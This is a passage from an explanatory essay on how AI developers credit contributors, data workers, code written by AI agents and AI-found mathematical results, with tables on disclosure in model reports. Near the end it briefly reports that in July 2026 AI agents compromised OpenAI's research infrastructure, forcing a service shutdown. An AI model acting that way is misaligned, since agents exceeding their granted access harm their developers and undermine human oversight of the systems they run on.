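None of the 61 tasks in GPT-4's list of contributors is approving the release. In the deployment area, where such a task would most likely appear, Sandhini Agarwal was "launch safety lead", Bianca Martin was "release program management lead", and Joanne Jang and Angela Jiang co-led the product work. These titles suggest that they prepared the launch, but not that any of them could approve or stop it.

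Six more people appear at the top of the additional contributions: Sam Altman, Katie Mayer, Bob McGrew, Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Peter Welinder. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, Murati its chief technology officer and Sutskever its chief scientist. These six are the only people on the list with neither a job description nor a task. Most readers would guess, probably correctly, that some of them made the decision to launch. But the list doesn't show whether Altman decided alone, whether the board had a say, or whether Agarwal could have delayed the launch if the safety tests had gone badly.

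GPT-4's list of contributors has no line for whoever approved the launch. The omission may not be deliberate, since contribution statements come from science, where the main thing to release is the paper itself. Still, OpenAI had already gone far beyond scientific custom by crediting the people who worked on pricing, so it could have added that line too.

### Names without methods

Beyond a few general remarks, the GPT-4 report gives no details of the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the training method or how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI acknowledges these omissions, yet its contributor list names people for each of these subjects.

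| What OpenAI withheld | Whom it named for related work |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Nick Ryder and Alex Paino as lead and vice lead, and 15 people under "optimization & architecture" |
| Hardware | Michael Petrov as lead for hardware correctness, and eight people under that task |
| Training compute | Christopher Berner as supercomputing lead, and ten people who scaled up the computer cluster |
| Dataset construction | Qiming Yuan as lead, and 36 people under "data" |
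| Training method | Jakub Pachocki and John Schulman as overall leads for pretraining and for reinforcement learning and alignment |

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details about the model: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The commercial reason is clear, since rivals could save time and money by copying a successful design. OpenAI doesn't explain the safety reason in the report, but it was presumably worried that the details would help less careful developers build equally capable models.

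Both reasons favour secrecy, so a reader can't tell how much weight each one carried. The safety argument is stronger for some items than for others. A full account of the training method might well help a competitor catch up, but it is hard to see how a rough figure for the dataset's size would be dangerous. For the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, Stanford researchers asked for that size to only one significant figure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the index's page on GPT-4, gives the model zero for data size and quotes the report's refusal as the reason.

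OpenAI recognised that secrecy had drawbacks and planned to show further technical details to outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". Those details might have allowed the advisers to judge the work, which ordinary readers could not do.

This limits how much the names help with accountability, because other people need to be able to judge an explanation as well as ask for one. Suppose a researcher suspects that a fault in the training data raised GPT-4's score on some test. The researcher can quickly find Yuan's name, but if Yuan replied that the data was fine, the researcher would have no description of the dataset to check the answer against. The names are more useful to someone who can demand internal documents, such as a court or a regulator, because they show whose documents to ask for.

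The list reveals a little about the methods. For example, it describes Rapha Gontijo-Lopes's role as "synthetic data", which suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on machine-generated text.

### The same questions for later models

OpenAI kept the general format for GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also has a long list that names leads for many areas. It puts most of the other people in large pools of "core contributors", with well over 150 names in the language pool alone, so a reader can rarely tell what anyone other than a lead did.

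A reader learns a bit more than before about who was responsible for the training data. Alex Carney, Alex Paino, Ian Sohl and Qiming Yuan led the work on pretraining data, and Sohl and Yuan are also listed more specifically as "data acquisition leads". But the list no longer includes the task of looking for leaked test questions. The person with the closest role is Ben Sokolowsky, the "eval lead", and the list doesn't show whether he or anyone else did such a search.

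The list names Johannes Heidecke as overall safety lead, Troy Peterson as lead for red teaming, and Tejal Patwardhan as lead for "preparedness", OpenAI's term for its work on catastrophic risks. Everyone else is listed in one group for preparedness, safety and policy, so a reader can no longer compare the people who trained the model to be safe with the people who tested it, as was possible for GPT-4.

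Mianna Chen led "model launch and deployment", and 24 people, including Altman, appear under "additional leadership". Again, nobody is listed as approving the release. According to the card, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of the preparedness tests before the release and recommended a risk rating, which was medium overall. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, the company would not release a model rated high until safeguards had lowered the rating. The contributor list has no heading for the group's members.

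OpenAI later tried two other formats. For o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI put the credits on a separate web page. The page credits safety work in detail, with separate lists for safety research, preparedness evaluations, and internal and external red teaming. It has no heading for data or for leaked test questions. Under "executive leadership" it lists eight people, with no detail about them except the word "organization" after three of the names.

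In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download. Their *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 124 contributors alphabetically without roles, so a reader can't use it to answer any of the four questions. The list omits Qiming Yuan and includes both Alex Paino and Sam Altman, but a reader who didn't know the names couldn't tell which of the two had ever worked on data.

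The card is much more open about the models, though. The larger one has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. OpenAI had withheld all of this for GPT-4. Part of the change was unavoidable, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but OpenAI chose to disclose the training time. It remained vague about the dataset, giving its size only as "trillions of tokens", or pieces of text.

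By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped the contributors' names. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no byline and omits the list of contributors that used to come at the end. The stakes were higher than for any earlier model because Astra was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance.

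| Question | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | o1 (2024) | gpt-oss (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sourced the training data? | A lead and 36 names | Leads | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Who checked for leaked test questions? | Eight names | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Who ran the safety evaluations? | Two co-leads and 24 names | Leads and a mixed pool | Leads and lists by task | No answer | Outside organisations, but no staff |
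| Who decided to release the model? | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | "Leadership", for one product |

The Astra card has less information about people than GPT-4's report, but in places it has more about the work. For example, it discusses leaked test material in enough detail that a reader can judge the explanation without knowing who wrote it. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warns that the score may be too high because Astra could have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

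The card also has a public log of changes. On September 22, 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test incorrectly. Nobody signed the correction, but a reader can see what changed and why. A reader who only wants accurate scores may find this explanation more useful than the name of the person who made the mistake.

The card gives slightly more information about the release decision than the older documents do. In late September OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. According to the appendix, an internal report on safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. A reader therefore knows that the advisers made a recommendation and the leadership decided, whereas for GPT-4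 a reader had six senior names with no role attached. The reader doesn't know who the advisers and leaders were for dots, or whether anyone disagreed.

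## Who made the training data, and are they named?

GPT-4's contributor list names the manager who ran human data operations, but none of the people who wrote or rated the examples. Most people whose work goes into a model's training data have never worked for the company that built the model, and technical reports rarely name them.

Several groups help make the training data. Writers, programmers and website users produce the text and code that a model learns from first. Publishers and other licensors sell companies the right to use their collections. Engineers crawl the web and filter what they find. Data workers, often freelancers or employees of outside firms known as vendors, write and rate example answers for the later stages of training. Companies also generate some data with existing models.

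### Writers, licensors and engineers

A technical report could credit the people who wrote its training data, but at most it credits whoever compiled the texts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, listed its public data sources for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose researchers published the answers in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*. The sources were a filtered copy of the web archive Common Crawl, Wikipedia, the BookCorpus dataset, and texts from arXiv and Stack Exchange. These few collections contain the work of an enormous number of writers. BookCorpus alone contains thousands of self-published books, but researchers who use it cite the people who collected the books rather than the writers.

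No report could list every author in the training data, and being one name among millions would do an author little good. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) are more concerned that authors have little say over how companies use their work, and that people who use a model may plagiarise a text without knowing it. Tracing a model's answer back to the texts behind it could help with both problems, and would also credit authors when their work contributes to an answer. But Wührl and her colleagues think basic questions are still open, such as which parts of an answer need attribution.

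Licensors would be much easier to name because there are few of them. Yet when Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed 13 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only IBM disclosed whose data it had licensed. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, the engineering association IEEE, and Scale, which is best known for supplying labelled data. AI21 said its contracts forbade it to name its suppliers. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic called the information proprietary and added that disclosing it "does not necessarily make the development more responsible".

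Anthropic has a point that a licensor's name reveals little about how the writers fared. IBM, for example, pays IEEE a licence fee, but a reader can't tell whether any of the money reaches the engineers who wrote the texts.

The engineers who crawl and filter the data usually get more credit than the other people who help make it. They are employees, so they appear in the contributor list if the company publishes one, as Ben Mann and Alec Radford did for GPT-3. When a company stops publishing names, they go uncredited like everyone else.

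AI companies' crawlers have public names, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Website owners need these names to tell a crawler to stay away. For a writer who objects to AI training, knowing a crawler's name is more useful than an acknowledgment in a report, but it helps only if the writer controls the website and the crawler hasn't already visited it.

### The people who write and rate answers

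A model that has only read the web can continue a text, but it isn't good at following instructions. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes how people helped to fix this:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings.
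3. OpenAI then trained the first model to give answers that the second one scored highly.

The contractors had a large influence on what the finished model treated as a good answer. OpenAI acknowledged this in the paper and warned that the contractors' preferences did not represent those of everyone who might use the model.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale, and chose them with a screening test. The paper describes the test, the instructions and an anonymous survey that 19 of the contractors answered. Respondents generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, although some found it repetitive. OpenAI thanked its labelers by name in the acknowledgments.

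This is exemplary by the standards of the field, but the contractors may have deserved more credit under the ICMJE rules, for the same reason as the six pharmacists in the invented prescription paper.

DeepSeek's list of contributors to DeepSeek-V3 includes about 30 annotators. Some appear with only initials and a surname, such as "R.J. Chen", which credits them but makes them a little harder to find. The list is organized by department, so these annotators are probably DeepSeek's own staff, and any workers at outside vendors may be missing.

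A more common practice is to name the managers. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million human comparisons between answers. In the acknowledgments, it thanked the annotators as a group and the employees who organised and checked their work by name. As with GPT-4 and the first Gemini models, readers know which manager to ask about the ratings, but the annotators have no published credit in their own names.

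### The Sama case

Around the time the InstructGPT contractors were thanked, OpenAI was also using data workers in Kenya, whose work became widely known only through the journalist Billy Perrigo's report in *TIME* in January 2023. He reported that OpenAI had signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, in late 2021. Around three dozen Sama employees read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter for such text, and the filter later became part of ChatGPT.

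Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama replied that its fee also had to cover managers, benefits and other costs, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. Workers told *TIME* that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

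OpenAI told *TIME* that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. That probably described the contract accurately, but OpenAI had chosen the vendor, the price and the kind of text the workers would have to read. Anyone who wanted an explanation needed to know about both companies, and a contributor list that names only OpenAI's staff would not have led them to Sama.

### What do data workers earn now?

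Later reporting suggests that low pay and insecure work are still common. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an investigation for the news agency AFP, Rojas (2025) found that the work generally pays a few dollars and that workers from Kenya to Colombia have started to organise for better wages and conditions. Some of the material is still grim. To teach a model to write autopsy reports, for example, people have to sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images.

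But data work now includes much better-paid jobs. In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported that raters in the United States who checked answers from Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 if they had more specialised knowledge. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said in the same year that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. AI21 pays its in-house data team between $60,000 and $150,000 a year, or at least $30 an hour for someone working 2,000 hours a year.

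These figures are hard to compare. The Sama figure is after tax and the others presumably aren't, AI21's range may include people who do engineering as well as annotation, and Mercor has an obvious interest in advertising high pay. They also don't show what a typical data worker earns, because journalists look for bad cases and recruiters advertise good ones, which leaves out many employers in between. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites a business database with almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Developers could provide better figures for their own models, but few do.

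### What companies disclosed in 2025

Three of the 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index cover data that people made specifically for the model:

- For **sources**, a company must name the five largest, such as an internal team or a particular vendor.
- For **instructions**, it must disclose what it told the people at each source to do.
- For **labour practices**, it must give their pay in dollars or local currency, any country where at least a quarter of them work, and the protections they have.

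None of the three indicators requires a company to name any workers, but most companies still fell short. At least two of the 13 met the indicator on sources, and at least three met each of the others. The counts can't be much higher, because eight companies met none of the three, and the only others that might have met them, Amazon and Alibaba, each scored on just two of the 12 indicators for acquiring data. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* confirms that people created and annotated some of the data for Amazon's models, but SOMO says the company refused to disclose which annotation services it used.

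| Company | Sources | Instructions | Labour practices | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | Yes | Yes | Yes | An in-house team in Israel, with a salary range |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | That it acquired no new human-generated data |
| Writer | No | Yes | Yes | The annotators' tasks, and that it doesn't know their working conditions |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Internal teams and unnamed vendors, with general standards for crowd workers |
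| Google | No | No | No | Its general guidelines for buying data work |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | That human annotators edited some examples |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | That "human trainers" provided some data |
| Meta | No | No | No | Nothing about human-generated data |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | No | No | No | Nothing that earned a point |

Even the points that companies earned are less informative than they look. Of the three companies that met the indicator on labour practices, only AI21 disclosed any information about pay. IBM got all three points by reporting that it had not acquired any new human-generated data. That answer is legitimate, but IBM licensed existing data from Scale, and people may well have written or labelled that data for someone else.

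Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, instead got its point by admitting ignorance, which the index accepts. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* quotes the company as "not aware" of its suppliers' labour practices. Writer did not know what the annotators earned, but it described their work in detail. It required a background in accounting for those who labelled patterns of financial risk, while medical experts added codes to patients' records and rewrote doctors' notes in plain language.

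The rule is sensible because it lets Wan and her colleagues separate companies that hide information from companies that never had it, and because customers learn something when a company admits it lacks the information. But a company that asks its vendors nothing can get the same point as one that publishes salaries.

OpenAI's practice had changed a lot since InstructGPT. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists all three indicators for o3 as "Not disclosed", and the company's general description of the data mentions "human trainers" only in passing. DeepSeek also got no points, although it had listed its annotators among the contributors to V3. In its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which covers a later model, R1, Stanford CRFM found no information on who the annotators were or how DeepSeek paid them. So a company can credit its annotators without disclosing their conditions.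 AI21, by contrast, disclosed salaries but named nobody.

Meta's description of its data in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* doesn't mention human annotators. Meta's answer about computing includes "annotation" in a list of jobs that ran on its own hardware, but the word could refer to annotation by people or by models.

### Does Google's security argument hold up?

Google refused to say who supplied the human-generated data for Gemini 2.5, but it was one of the few companies to explain its refusal at any length. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google said that detailed reporting about training data gives attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating that data.

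The argument for secrecy is partly right about vendors' names. Someone who wanted to corrupt Gemini's training could take a job at a vendor, bribe its staff or break into its computers, and would first have to know which vendor to target. But secrecy offers limited protection, since vendors recruit openly and their workers know, or can often guess, whose model they are rating. The *Guardian* found GlobalLogic's raters, so a determined attacker could probably have found them too.

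The argument is much weaker for pay and location. Disclosing workers' hourly pay or the counselling they can get doesn't help anyone tamper with a dataset. An attacker might conceivably look for badly paid workers to bribe, but the index only covers countries with at least a quarter of the workforce, which would be a poor guide to finding them.

A company could also get the point for labour practices without naming its vendors. Stanford's sample answer describes an unnamed vendor in Kenya that pays workers 15,000 shillings a month and has protections against toxic content. Google could have given the same kind of answer.

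Google didn't actually use the security argument for pay and location. Its answer to that question describes the guidelines it developed with Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, for buying what the industry calls "data enrichment". They have five steps:

1. Choose a suitable way of paying, and pay everyone more than the local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before starting the full project.
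3. Find workers who are suited to the task.
4. Give them instructions or training that someone has checked.
5. Set up regular ways for them to communicate with the company.

These are good rules, and the one on pay would rule out some of the worst cases if companies followed it. However, Google described a company-wide policy and didn't state what the people who worked on Gemini 2.5 had earned, so Stanford gave it no point. When Stanford asked for the workers' instructions, Google replied that its policy was to provide instructions. None of the five steps involves publishing anything or crediting the workers, so an outsider can't check whether a company followed them.

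Anthropic gave a more straightforward reason for withholding its vendors' names: to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. A rival could hire the same vendor and ask for similar data. Rivals could also use pay figures to outbid a company for good annotators. Commercial sensitivity therefore seems a more natural explanation than security for secrecy about pay, though Google hasn't offered it.

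Anthropic disclosed more than Google about protections. It works only with platforms that share its "belief in providing fair and ethical compensation", and its standard contract requires vendors of crowd work to meet minimum standards for workers' wellbeing and to "consider implementing best practices". It also got no point, because it gave no pay figures. The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, contains almost the same promise. But the Claude 4 card referred readers to a published agreement for details, while the newer one refers to "our procurement contracts", which are harder for an outsider to look up.

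### Companies name models more readily than people

Some training data has no human author in the usual sense because another model generated it. A technical report would normally name that model when describing the training method, and companies are fairly willing to do so. At least five of the 13 companies in the index met the indicator on sources of synthetic data, while at least two met the one on sources of human data.

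Google withheld its human sources for security reasons, but disclosed that models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families had generated synthetic data for Gemini 2.5. IBM named five such models, including two from the French company Mistral and one from Microsoft. AI21 used its own Jamba 1.5 and an early version of Jamba 1.6. Its staff then chose between answers that the early version had produced.

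Naming a model is easier than naming the people who made the data, because a model has no privacy to protect and a company that uses its own earlier model doesn't expose a supplier. But synthetic data can hide human work. The instruction-following models that IBM used were themselves trained on examples of good answers, some of which people probably wrote or rated. A company can truthfully report that it bought no new human data while benefiting from data work that another company paid for years earlier.

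A company may not know that a model wrote some of its training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data, and then noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

### What open projects document

Two open projects show that better records are possible, at least for part of the chain. BigScience, a collaboration of volunteer researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, released the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022. The BLOOM paper groups its several hundred authors by the kind of work they did, with one category for people who found, organised and processed the data and another for those who worked on prompts. People who did several kinds of work appear several times.

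BigScience also published a paper on the dataset. Volunteers who knew the languages helped to choose the sources. About 62% of the text came from sources that the project had selected and documented, and the rest came from a web crawl. Someone who found a good collection of Basque or Vietnamese text could therefore be named as an author, whereas a commercial lab might treat the same work as procurement.

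The contribution statement for OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, names the people who built the training dataset. More importantly, the institute published the dataset itself, so anyone can search it for a particular writer's work. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool for finding passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. This is a practical step towards the attribution that Wührl and colleagues discuss, and one of them, Kyle Lo, works at the institute. However, the tool misses paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the model got the wording from that document.

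Neither project had a large workforce of paid raters, though. BLOOM relied on volunteers who wanted to be authors. The first OLMo was trained to follow instructions using existing public datasets, in which models such as GPT-4 had written or rated many of the answers. Both projects are good precedents for documenting texts and crediting data engineers, but they offer little guidance to a company with thousands of workers at several vendors.

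### Should companies publish data workers' names?

The simplest reason to publish the names is fairness. A company that credits the people who handled pricing, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, should arguably also credit the people who wrote the model's example answers. Many data workers sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from telling a future employer which model they worked on, and a published list would let employers see this for themselves. Credit matters most for expert annotators, since a doctor who spent a year correcting a model's medical answers has done something close to research.

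Accountability is a weaker reason to name the workers. If thousands of ratings are bad, the cause is more likely to be unclear instructions or impossible deadlines than one careless person. The developer or the vendor decides both, so a reader would learn more from the instructions, the vendor's name and the time allowed per task. Publishing only the workers' names could direct blame at the people with the least control over the result.

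Naming data workers could also put them at risk. Someone who labels extremist propaganda, or decides how a model should answer questions about an authoritarian government, may not want strangers to know. Others may not want their families or future employers to find out that they spent months reading descriptions of sexual abuse. Google's security argument is more convincing for names than it was for pay, because an attacker could use a list of raters to find people to bribe or threaten.

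There is little evidence about whether the workers want to be named. The movement Rojas describes is campaigning for better wages and conditions, and a line in the acknowledgments would be an odd substitute for those. The workers who described the Sama project to *TIME* in January 2023 spoke anonymously. By that summer, several former Sama workers, including Mophat Okinyi, had publicly given their names and petitioned Kenyan lawmakers to investigate. People who had done similar work for the same employer made different choices about being named, and a person's choice can change within months as circumstances change.

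A company could ask each worker whether they want to be listed by full name, by initials or a pseudonym, or only as part of a group. It would have to make clear that refusing to be named won't affect their chances of future work, which is hard to guarantee to a freelancer. A developer that buys its ratings through a vendor may not even know who the workers are, so its contract would have to require the vendor to ask them.

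## Who wrote the code, and how is work done by AI models credited?

Software engineers are easier to credit than data workers because most of them are employees of the company that publishes the report. A large model needs several kinds of code from them:

- Data pipelines collect, filter and de-duplicate the training text.
- Distributed training code splits the work across thousands of chips and restarts the run when some of them fail.
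- Low-level routines, often called kernels, make each chip do its calculations quickly.
- Reinforcement-learning environments set the model tasks, such as fixing a bug, and score its attempts.
- Serving code runs the finished model for its users.

A mistake in any of these can change how the model behaves or how well it scores. For example, a bug in a data pipeline left test questions in GPT-3's training data.

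All five would fall under "software" in CRediT. Some company lists are more specific. OpenAI credited Scott Gray with GPT-3's kernels, and its GPT-4 list has a heading for distributed training. Reinforcement-learning environments became a major part of the work mostly after those lists, with models that reason at length. By then few companies still described what each person did, so the people who build these environments probably get the least public credit.

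### How far can an outsider check a credit?

OpenAI's GPT-4 contribution list credits Phil Tillet as "Triton lead" and Mikhail Pavlov as "software correctness lead". Triton is a programming language for writing kernels. Tillet created it and OpenAI publishes its source code, so anyone can look up what he wrote and when, but not which kernels OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Readers can learn about Pavlov's work only from his title. He presumably had to make sure that the training code worked as intended, which must have been one of the most important jobs on the list. The code is closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can see what his team tested or which faults it found.

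Publishing even part of the code can make credit more specific. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes DualPipe, a method that keeps chips busy while they exchange data, but the report's list of about 200 names doesn't show who devised it. When DeepSeek released the DualPipe code in February 2025, it named Jiashi Li, Chengqi Deng and Wenfeng Liang, the company's chief executive, as the developers, though readers still don't know how the three divided the work.

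A public change history can show that too. The Allen Institute for AI develops OLMo's training code in the open, using Git, a tool that stores every change with a name, a date and a short description. Suppose a reader suspects that the code fed some documents to the model twice. The reader can:

1. find the code that loads the data, and read it;
2. look up who last changed each line;
3. read any public discussion of that change, including who approved it;
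4. run the code on the published data to see whether the suspicion is right.

The reader could learn only which people worked on training from OLMo's contribution statement alone. With the code and data, the reader can also judge the programmers' explanation, or do without one.

Change histories are also an imperfect record of who did what. Programmers type in their own names, and Git doesn't check them. The last person to change a line may only have corrected its spacing. If a team writes code privately and one member uploads it, the history lists all of it under that member's name. An approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

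### When an AI system writes the code

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. A year later Dario Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Ten lines that decide which documents a model is trained on can matter more than thousands of lines of routine tests, and a company can choose whether to count lines, characters or changes.

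Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that OpenAI's employees produced 99.8% of their output tokens with Codex, the company's coding agent. The figure compares Codex with ChatGPT and leaves out whatever people typed themselves, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's work was written by AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a fuller account. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. By that measure, agents did about three quarters of the combined hours. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. The agents mostly wrote code. They also gave technical help and monitored experiments, but did very little high-level planning.

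People still had to steer them. Over the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI adds that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". It does not name those people or report what share of the code was written by AI.

The model reports are even less informative, since none of the contributor lists discussed so far has an entry for AI-written code. Google disclosed that Gemini models helped draft the MedGemma report, but that disclosure concerns the text rather than the code.

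Even a detailed list of engineers might now miss people who wrote code. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that over a quarter of what workers in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding.

Suppose that, in the invented prescription paper, Okafor asked an AI agent to write the program that removes test prescriptions from the training data. A second agent tested the program, and Okafor approved it after a quick look. The program missed 300 test prescriptions. The CRediT table would still list Okafor under "software" and "data curation". This sentence would be more accurate: "An AI agent wrote the filter, another agent tested it, and Okafor approved it." Okafor deserves less credit for the program than before, but is just as accountable for it.

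Some programmers already record AI contributions to their code. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, by default adds a line naming Claude as co-author to each change it saves. The Linux project separates credit from accountability more strictly. It asks contributors to name AI tools in an "Assisted-by" line, but only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code and takes responsibility for it.

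AI companies could therefore probably work out roughly which parts of a model's code AI wrote and who approved them. The records would not include code pasted in from a chat window. But a rough figure for each of the five kinds of code, with the name of the person who approved that code, would be more informative than a company-wide percentage. OpenAI also has a practical reason to track its agents' work. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

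But an approval means less if the approver can't keep up with the code. A researcher whose agents do three days' work every day can't read all of it as carefully as they would read a colleague's code. Companies would have to report how people reviewed the code as well as who approved it.

### Who signs a result that an AI system found?

Mathematicians have argued about AI credit much more openly than AI companies have, partly because AI systems solved many famous mathematical problems in 2026. Quanta Magazine described the dispute that November in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* By then, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

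Most journals would reject Anthropic's byline because they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers. The committee holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. This is a good reason, since a model has no job or reputation of its own to lose, and its developer may retire it before anyone finds a mistake in the paper.

The rule works less well for credit. If an AI system found a proof by itself, the person who typed in the question may fail ICMJE's first criterion, a substantial contribution to the research. Under a strict reading, the paper could have no author. Listing that person as the author anyway looks a lot like gift authorship.

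Waites (2026) tried to be open about AI's role in writing *Artificial Organisations*. He built a system of AI agents, called PCE, that wrote the paper about itself under his direction, over about 500 small projects. Waites is the only author, but the contribution statement includes the line "PCE composed the text". He put the statement at the start so that readers know how he produced the text before they read it. Human oversight was necessary, since the system's own checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated.

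The AI system appears under "contributions", while a human who tested the software and searched the literature appears only in the acknowledgments, as "PJ". This is a little odd, but a reader knows who did what and whom to ask.

Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that another team, of four physicists, published a paper in February 2026 with Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Weil can answer questions by email, but unless he also worked on a calculation, he can't explain it much better than anyone else who has read it.

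In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and the paper reporting the result lists only "OpenAI" as its author. After a writer on the blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people "at the end of the funnel". In the blog's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Lance Fortnow agreed with him about this paper.

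Bubeck has a point, because the people who built the model probably contributed far more to the proof than whoever typed the prompt. A company is also easier to hold to account than a model, because it has money, lawyers and a reputation. But people outside OpenAI contributed too. Mathematicians wrote the papers the model learned from, and data workers may have rated its answers. Naming only the company also gives no individual credit, and ICMJE allows group names only if the group identifies the members who take responsibility.

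Anthropic's byline is accurate if Claude found the argument, and it gives no employee credit for a discovery they didn't make. Claude can do part of what accountability requires, since anyone with access to it can ask it to explain a step. But it can't suffer consequences if the explanation is wrong, so Anthropic has to answer for the paper whether or not the company's name is in the byline. The credit is of little use to Claude, which doesn't need to be hired or promoted, and benefits Anthropic more because "Claude" is also the name of its product.

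Anthropic's staff don't always follow this practice. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, used his own website to announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that he proved it "working with Claude". He posted four pages of text and 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Nobody could read all of that, but readers can direct questions about it to Alpöge.

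### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of the opposing view. It states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans" and that nobody should give them to automated systems. Sixteen mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars wrote it after a conference in Leiden, and it came out on June 2, 2026, before most of these disputes. By late November it had 4,445 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union.

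They argue that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". A model can combine ideas from hundreds of papers without citing any. If the model is then given the credit, the people who had those ideas lose credit for them. The declaration therefore asks authors who use AI to search for the sources that made a result possible and to say in the paper if they can't find them all.

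The declaration goes further on accountability than many journal rules. Under the declaration, human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of a result and for "the completeness and accuracy of citations", so they can't blame the model for leaving out someone's work.

Looking for the sources of a proof could be a heavy burden for a mathematician who gets a long one from a model and doesn't know where its steps came from. But someone has to do it, and the person who wants to publish the proof is the obvious candidate.

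The declaration is less convincing on work to which people contributed very little. It denies credit to the AI system, but the person who ran the system may not deserve it either. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman praises much of the text but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries.

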